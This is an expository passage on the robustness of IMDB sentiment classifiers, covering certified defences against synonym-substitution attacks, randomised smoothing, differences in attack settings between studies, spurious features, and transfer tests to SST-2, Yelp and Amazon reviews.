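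For a layer with weights a_i and a constant b, where each input x_i lies between l_i and u_i, the range is μ − r to μ + r, with

μ = Σ a_i(l_i + u_i)/2 + b and r = Σ |a_i|(u_i − l_i)/2

In the example, μ is 0.9 and r is 0.6. In a neural network, the output ranges of one layer become the input ranges of the next, so the computer needs only one pass through the network.

The ranges can be wider than necessary because the method ignores how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose two parts of a network always produce the same number, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up over many layers, so the method can fail to certify a stable prediction. Certified accuracy, the share of reviews with a correct and certified prediction, is therefore a lower limit on robust accuracy.

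To keep the ranges narrow, Jia and colleagues also use them in training. Instead of reducing only the ordinary loss, which measures the classifier's error on the training reviews, they reduce

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the loss over all versions

where κ sets the importance of the worst case. For IMDB they used a κ of 0.8 and widened the ranges gradually during training.

They compared this with data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of each training review, four in this case. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 IMDB test reviews, first under a version of the genetic attack and then as certified by the interval method.

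| Training | Bag of words, attacked | Bag of words, certified | CNN, attacked | CNN, certified | LSTM, attacked | LSTM, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.6% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Augmentation | 34.6% | 3.5% | 35.2% | 0.3% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Certified training | 70.5% | 68.9% | 75.0% | 74.2% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

For the CNN with certified training, robust accuracy on these reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the normally trained CNN, the limits are 0.1% and 7.9%, and the upper limit, which comes from the attack, is enough to show that the model is fragile. Data augmentation helps, but a few random copies include only a tiny fraction of the versions when a review has 10³¹ of them. Jia and colleagues tried up to 64 copies per review, and robust accuracy was still far below that of certified training.

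The main drawback of certified training is lower accuracy on unaltered reviews, which fell from 89% to 81% for the CNN. The plain bag-of-words classifier from 2011 scored 88.23%. Certified training also takes two to four times as long per pass through the data, but checking the certificates for 1,000 reviews takes five seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

An attack that relies on a bad synonym may prove nothing, but a certificate is still useful when the list contains bad synonyms, because it covers every listed version of a review, including all the sensible ones. A bad list can still harm the classifier during training by forcing it to ignore differences that matter. For example, the list used by Jia and colleagues allows "best" to become "better", and such replacements may account for some of the lost accuracy.

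Chains of near-synonyms soon connect words with opposite meanings, which undermines the simpler defence of treating all synonyms as the same word. When Jia and colleagues followed these chains through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 were in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". In the original genetic attack, repeated replacements could move a word along such a chain. Jia and colleagues prevent this by taking every replacement from the synonyms of the original word.

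### Randomised smoothing and recent methods

Interval bounds become too wide to be useful for a network as deep as BERT. *CluCERT* (2025) applies an alternative, randomised smoothing, to large language models. This method makes many randomly altered copies of a text, has the classifier label each one, and takes the most common label as the answer.

A simple variant with random deletion shows why this helps. Suppose the program deletes each word with 90% probability. If an attacker replaces *k* words, the chance that a copy contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^k. The attack leaves all other copies unchanged. For five replacements the chance is 41%, so if 95% of copies were originally labelled "positive", at least 54% still would be. With six, the guaranteed share falls to 48%, which is no longer a majority.

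Unlike the certificates of Jia and colleagues, this guarantee covers only a limited number of replacements, but they can be any words. Long reviews help because a tenth of a 230-word review is 23 words, which may be enough to reveal the opinion, while a tenth of a 20-word sentence is only two. *AdaptDel* (2025), which uses random deletion and adapts the deletion rate, also finds that longer texts can be smoothed more without losing accuracy.

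*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out that smoothing certificates are probabilistic, because the program estimates the share of votes from a sample of copies. They also apply to the whole voting procedure and don't guarantee the original classifier's prediction on a single text.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applies smoothing to the model's internal representation of a text and reports a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB, beating the next-best method in its comparison by 7.2%. It also shows that smoothing can reduce ordinary accuracy. An earlier method, SAFER, gained some robustness, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

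Studies from 2025 and 2026 give no single best score for IMDB because they allow different changes and measure different things. *S-GBT* (2026) seeks to certify predictions against word replacements from a list of nearest neighbours, much as Jia and colleagues did. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* certifies predictions against small spelling changes. *AdaptDel* measures accuracy under five attacks on IMDB and two other datasets, and finds its method's robustness statistically comparable to that of an earlier deletion method.

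Attacks have also improved, partly by changing more of the text. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a new genetic attack that lowers accuracy more than two other attacks do. But in one test on BERT, it changed 21% of the words, while the others changed 12% to 14%.

### Why the scores vary between studies

The list of allowed synonyms affects the score at least as much as the classifier does. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's apparent advantage over the genetic attack came from looser limits. They compared the two search methods under the same limits, using single-sentence reviews from the Pang-Lee data. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, but it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

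Even descriptions of the same attack differ. Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler requires a word similarity of 0.7, but Morris and colleagues give 0.5, as do Hauser and colleagues. Readers comparing TextFooler scores need to know which limit each study used.

A longer review gives an attack more words to replace, but it usually also contains more evidence of the opinion that the attack must overcome. To mislead BERT, TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about 13 words, and 16.7% of the words in single sentences, or about 3 words. Alzantot and colleagues cut reviews to 100 words, which removes some of the replaceable words and some of the evidence, so their success rate does not carry over directly to full reviews or to a classifier that receives the first 512 tokens.

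Attacks are slow, so researchers usually run them on only some of the 25,000 test reviews, which makes the scores less precise. An accuracy of 75% measured on 1,000 reviews has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. At the same accuracy, the margin is 3.8 points with 500 reviews, the number that *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses for one comparison on IMDB.

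The rise in certified accuracy from 74.2% in 2019 to 76.45% in 2022 is weak evidence of progress. If the two figures came from separate samples of 1,000 reviews, chance could explain the gap. The test conditions also seem to have differed, because the runner-up in the 2022 comparison must have scored about 69% to 71%, less than Jia and colleagues had already reported.

### Sensitivity to wording and reliance on spurious features

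Jia and colleagues describe a negative IMDB review that began "I've finally found a movie worse than". When the genetic attack replaced "found" with "discovered", the CNN's prediction changed to positive. The CNN was too sensitive to wording, since both versions express the same opinion. This can happen even if neither word is correlated with the label in the training data, because the CNN may respond unpredictably to small changes when a review is close to its boundary between labels.

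A classifier can also be stable under synonym replacement while ignoring the reviewer's opinion. If it labels every review that mentions a certain director as positive, replacing words with synonyms won't reveal the problem, because the director's name has no synonyms. The prediction could even be certified as robust.

Certified training might encourage this kind of reliance. Jia and colleagues noticed that a classifier could reach high certified accuracy by relying on words outside their synonym vocabulary, which the attacker can't change, so they deleted those words from the reviews. But 24,389 of the 50,000 remaining words also have no synonyms on their list, so the same incentive persists. They do not report whether names or genre words gained influence during certified training.

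The two faults can overlap. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's replacements in Yelp reviews were usually rare, with a median of 19 occurrences in the training data, compared with 4,240 for the words they replaced. This points to sensitivity, because the training data contained too few examples for BERT to learn how reviewers use the new words. But 55% of the replacements were relatively more common in reviews with the opposite label, versus 27% of the original words. Some attacks may therefore work by inserting words that BERT has learned to associate with the wrong label.

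Repeating the same replacement in many reviews would help separate these explanations. Suppose an experimenter changes "film" to "movie" in a thousand reviews. If the probability of "positive" falls in nearly all of them, the classifier is relying on a spurious feature by treating "movie" as a sign of dislike. If the probability rises in about half and falls in the rest, the classifier is reacting to the change of wording without associating either word with a particular label.

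## Testing on other kinds of text

A transfer test trains a classifier on reviews from one source and scores it on text from another, such as restaurant reviews or tweets. If the classifier relies on a feature that predicts sentiment only in the IMDB dataset, its accuracy should fall on the new text. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives this reason for using transfer tests to measure dependence on misleading patterns. But accuracy can also fall because the new text is shorter, harder to classify or labelled by a different rule, so a fall alone does not show that the classifier relies on such a feature.

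### From full reviews to single sentences

Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on IMDB and tested them on SST-2, which contains single sentences by professional film critics. They also trained classifiers on SST-2 and tested them on IMDB. The LSTMs in the table start from word2vec or GloVe, two sets of word vectors learned from general text.

| Classifier | Trained on IMDB, tested on IMDB | Trained on IMDB, tested on SST-2 | Fall | Trained on SST-2, tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDB | Fall |
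|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9% | 78.3% | 7.6 | 80.6% | 73.9% | 6.8 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 89.9% | 63.7% | 26.3 | 87.5% | 78.0% | 9.5 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 91.3% | 79.9% | 11.4 | 87.4% | 82.1% | 5.3 |
| BERT, base size | 91.8% | 87.6% | 4.3 | 91.9% | 87.5% | 4.4 |
| BERT, large size | 92.9% | 88.6% | 4.3 | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% | 3.4 | 95.6% | 92.8% | 2.8 |

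Among models trained on IMDB, the pretrained ones lose the least accuracy on other text. When models are trained on other text and tested on IMDB, only RoBERTa does notably better, and the larger BERT loses as much accuracy as the LSTM with GloVe. The larger BERT is no more robust than the smaller one, whereas RoBERTa, which had more pretraining data, does better than both. The amount of general text can't be the whole explanation, because Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe learned from about 840 billion tokens and BERT from only about 3 billion.

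A high score on IMDB does not predict a high score on SST-2. The LSTM with word2vec beats the bag-of-words classifier by 4 points on IMDB but scores 14.6 points lower on SST-2.

Both LSTMs trained on the same IMDB reviews and could learn the same spurious correlations, yet one lost 15 points more than the other. It may have relied more on those correlations, or its word vectors may have been poorly suited to short sentences. The training method also affects accuracy on other datasets. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) trained RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from one sentiment dataset at a time, using five datasets including IMDB. Having the model fill a blank in a template, instead of adding a new output layer, raised average accuracy on the other datasets by about two points.

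### Differences between IMDB and SST-2

Both datasets consist of film reviews, but they differ in several other ways.

| Property | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | about 230 words | about 19 words |
| Authors | users of a website | professional critics |
| Subject | usually the whole film | often one aspect of a film |
| Source of the label | the reviewer's star score | annotators who read the sentence |
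| Middling opinions | leaves out scores of 5 and 6 | leaves out sentences that annotators found neutral |

The difference in length alone could cause a large fall in accuracy. Suppose a classifier interprets each expression of opinion correctly 70% of the time, makes its mistakes independently, and chooses the label that most of the expressions support. It would correctly label 90% of reviews with nine such expressions, but only 78% of sentences with three. That is a fall of 12 points, about the same as for the LSTM with GloVe, even though this classifier uses only expressions of opinion.

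The labelling rules also differ. A reviewer who gives a film 8 out of 10 may write that "the middle hour drags". That remark is part of a positive review in IMDB, but would be labelled negative as a separate sentence in SST-2. A classifier that has learned how much criticism a favourable review can contain may therefore label some negative sentences positive.

The boundary a classifier learns between labels in one kind of text can also be wrong for another. *Mixed Feelings* (2025) compares Norwegian patient feedback with a collection of Norwegian reviews, using positive, negative and neutral labels. A classifier trained on the reviews labelled 59% of the negative patient comments as neutral. The study suggests that the loss in performance was partly due to differences in how common each label was. IMDB and SST-2 have no neutral label, but a classifier can still misplace the boundary between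 positive and negative.

### Comparing with a classifier trained on the new text

One way to separate these explanations is to train the same kind of classifier on the new text and see how well it does there. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the usual measure, the fall from the original score, the source drop. They call the shortfall against a classifier trained on the new text the target drop. The two are related as follows:

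source drop = target drop + (score on the original text − score of a classifier trained on the new text)

The part in brackets measures how much harder the new text is, even with suitable training data. The table applies this to the move from IMDB to SST-2. It uses the rounded scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, so some source drops differ by 0.1 from the falls above.

| Classifier | Source drop | Due to harder text | Target drop |
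|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 7.6 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 26.2 | 2.4 | 23.8 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 11.4 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| BERT, base size | 4.2 | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa | 3.3 | −1.3 | 4.6 |

The bag-of-words classifier loses more than twice as much accuracy as RoBERTa when measured by source drop, but half as much when measured by target drop. Most of its source drop comes from the difficulty of classifying short sentences by counting words. RoBERTa's small source drop understates how much it loses by training on IMDB instead of SST-2, because it scores higher on SST-2 than on IMDB when trained on the matching dataset. RoBERTa is still far more accurate than the bag-of-words classifier on SST-2, at 91.0% against 78.3%.

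The target drop isn't a pure measure of reliance on spurious features either, because a classifier trained on SST-2 can use spurious features of SST-2, which raises the reference score. Training sets should also be the same size. Calderon and colleagues give every sentiment domain in their benchmark 10,000 training examples, whereas IMDB and SST-2 differ in the number and length of their texts.

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use human performance as another baseline. They train models on SST-2 and test them on IMDB and three sets of business or product reviews. They also have people label 1,000 texts from each new dataset after seeing a few SST-2 examples. If people also do worse on the new text, the text or its labels are probably part of the problem. People averaged 81.3% and the best model 74.6% across all eight language tasks in the benchmark, but those averages are weak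 evidence about sentiment in particular.

### Whether Amazon and Yelp reviews are a hard test

Researchers often test IMDB classifiers on Amazon or Yelp reviews. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that many such pairings are too easy and that researchers had chosen datasets by popularity. They built the BOSS benchmark using three rules: the training dataset should be large and diverse, the test datasets should come from different sources and differ in meaning, and accuracy should fall substantially between the training dataset and the test datasets.

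They considered seven sentiment datasets, including IMDB. To measure how similar the datasets were, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, averaged the lists over each dataset, and compared the averages on a scale where identical datasets score 100. They then trained T5 on Amazon reviews and tested it on all seven. The table leaves out a second set of Amazon reviews.

| Test dataset | Similarity to Amazon | Similarity to IMDB | Accuracy after training on Amazon |
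|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 36.67 | 90.94% |
| IMDB | 36.67 | 100 | 92.69% |
| Yelp | 49.22 | 39.88 | 89.25% |
| SST | 33.70 | 84.62 | 75.16% |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.74 | 46.95 | 49.90% |
| DynaSent (sentences chosen or written to be difficult) | 57.30 | 32.69 | 47.38% |

Yuan and colleagues rejected IMDB as their training dataset because it has no neutral label. For the film-review test set they chose SST instead, which was slightly less similar to Amazon and caused a much larger fall in performance. They also criticised the common pairing of IMDB and SST, because a similarity of 84.62 makes it hard to distinguish a transfer test from an ordinary one.

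SST has three labels in this comparison and IMDB has two, so random guessing would score 33% on SST and 50% on IMDB. The 17.5-point accuracy gap between them therefore combines the effect of the number of labels with the effects of length, authorship and the other differences in the earlier table. Similarity between datasets is a poor guide to difficulty. DynaSent and Yelp have a similarity of 88.99, but T5's accuracy differs between them by 42 points.

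Even so, 92.69% on IMDB is strong evidence that the shift from Amazon to IMDB is not hard for a pretrained model. Moving from IMDB to other reviews seems to be easy too, at least for Yelp. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models on common training sets. After training on IMDB, OPT-125M, a small language model, scored 89.14% on IMDB and 91.04% on Yelp. For 14 pairs of training and test sets across several tasks, at least one model scored over 90% on the original test set and lost no more than 3 points on the new one. They conclude that, compared with other tasks, sentiment classification is of little further use for testing this kind of robustness.

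*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) calls IMDB, Amazon and TripAdvisor reviews "highly divergent". It trains on three of four datasets and tests on the fourth, leaving out each one in turn. Training on several sources weakens a correlation that holds in only one of them, but the classifier can still learn any shortcut that the review sites share.

BOSS has the opposite weakness. Its makers chose test sets partly because a model did badly on them, so large drops in performance on BOSS don't show what would happen on a typical new source. The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still lists BOSS among the benchmarks for language models.

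### Prompted language models

A language model given only an instruction has not been trained on IMDB labels for the task, so it has no in-domain IMDB score to compare with its scores on other text. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, given only an instruction, with the T5 model trained on Amazon. GPT-3.5 was less accurate on Amazon (85.6% against 90.9%) but far more accurate on DynaSent (74.5% against 47.4%) and tweets (68.3% against 49.9%). They warn that GPT-3.5's pretraining data may have included any of these datasets.

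Calderon and colleagues varied the source of the solved examples in the prompt, using Amazon product reviews and airline reviews. With four examples, GPT-4's average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 95.2 when the examples came from the same domain as the test text and 94.7 when they came from another. Its worst source drop was 11 points and its worst target drop was 2, so at least 9 of those 11 points came from the target text being harder. The best fine-tuned model's average fell from 95.5 to 91.7, and its worst target drop was 10.2.

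These models date from 2023, and neither study prompted them with IMDB reviews. A similar test on a current model would show whether IMDB examples shift its labels towards IMDB's labelling rule, but the effect would probably be small.

### Controls that could isolate a spurious feature

To find out why a classifier trained on full IMDB reviews is less accurate on SST-2, an experimenter could first remove the difference in length by cutting IMDB reviews to single sentences. The star score often wouldn't fit the sentence that remained, so annotators would have to label the excerpts, which would also remove the difference in label source. If the classifier did as badly on these excerpts as on SST-2, the style of the critics quoted in SST-2 and their choice of films would be very unlikely to be the cause.

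Hendrycks and colleagues stayed on one website and changed only the subject, using Yelp reviews of American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants. A bag-of-words classifier trained on American restaurants scored 87.2% on American restaurants, 82.4% on Chinese ones and 81.8% on Italian ones. Training on Chinese restaurants gave 82.2% on Chinese restaurants, so the lower score there came entirely from harder reviews. Training on Italian restaurants gave 87.2% on Italian ones, so the lower score there reflects training on the wrong cuisine. BERT scored at least as well on the other three cuisines as on American restaurants. Most of the scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests test sets of about 500 reviews, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

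The links in the IMDB dataset would allow a similar split by genre. A researcher could train a classifier on everything except horror and test it on horror. A classifier trained on an equal number of horror reviews would provide the reference score. The website, labelling rule and mix of authors would stay roughly the same. But some opinion words change meaning between genres. "Terrifying" is praise for a horror film and a complaint about a film for small children, so even here, any drop in the score would not come only from spurious features.

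To measure the effect of one feature, the experimenter has to change that feature alone. The experimenter could train one classifier on ordinary IMDB reviews and a second on the same reviews with all names masked. Length, style and labelling rules affect both equally. Suppose the first scores 94% on IMDB and 89% on the new text, while the second scores 93.5% and 90%. Masking the names has reduced the drop in accuracy from 5 points to 3.5, so names account for at most about a third of it. Training a third classifier with an equal number of randomly chosen words masked would show whether masking itself has an effect.

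The classifier must also not have seen the new text in training. SST-2 consists of sentences from the Pang-Lee data, often called "Rotten Tomatoes", so training on one and testing on the other reuses many sentences. Gupta and colleagues report 99.6% accuracy on the original reviews in the IMDB contrast set, 4.3 points above the same model's ordinary test score, probably because those reviews come from IMDB's training half. Experimenters should settle every choice before they look at the new labels. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), which transfers small classifiers from SST-2 and tweets to 20,000 Amazon reviews, fixes all predictions before comparing them with the labels.

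### What a small fall leaves open

A small fall in accuracy shows that what the classifier learned from IMDB also works on the new text, but not that the classifier learned only to recognise opinions. Ratings such as "8/10" may also predict the label on other review sites, so a classifier could rely on them there without losing accuracy. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses IMDB, SST-2 and Amazon's film and television reviews. The Amazon reviews cover the same subject as IMDB, so names and genre words could still predict the label there.

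The new text may instead lack a feature that the classifier learned to use. Restaurant reviews rarely mention film directors, so a classifier that treats "Spielberg" as praise will almost never make that mistake on Yelp. It also loses any accuracy that the name added on IMDB, but this loss is small because few IMDB reviews contain any one name. Ratings are much more common, but by the earlier estimate they account for only about one point of BERT's accuracy, which would be at most a quarter of its 4.3-point fall on SST-2.

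If the new text is easier, a model can score higher on it than on the kind of text it was trained on, even when training on the new text would have raised that score further. After training on IMDB, OPT-125M scored about two points higher on Yelp than on IMDB. If it would have scored 95% on Yelp after training on Yelp, then training on film reviews instead lowered its Yelp score by 4 points.

Transfer tests are most likely to expose a spurious feature when it is common in the new text and its link with the label has reversed. For directors' names, a suitable test set would be newer film reviews, including many reviews of bad films by directors whose earlier work reviewers praised.
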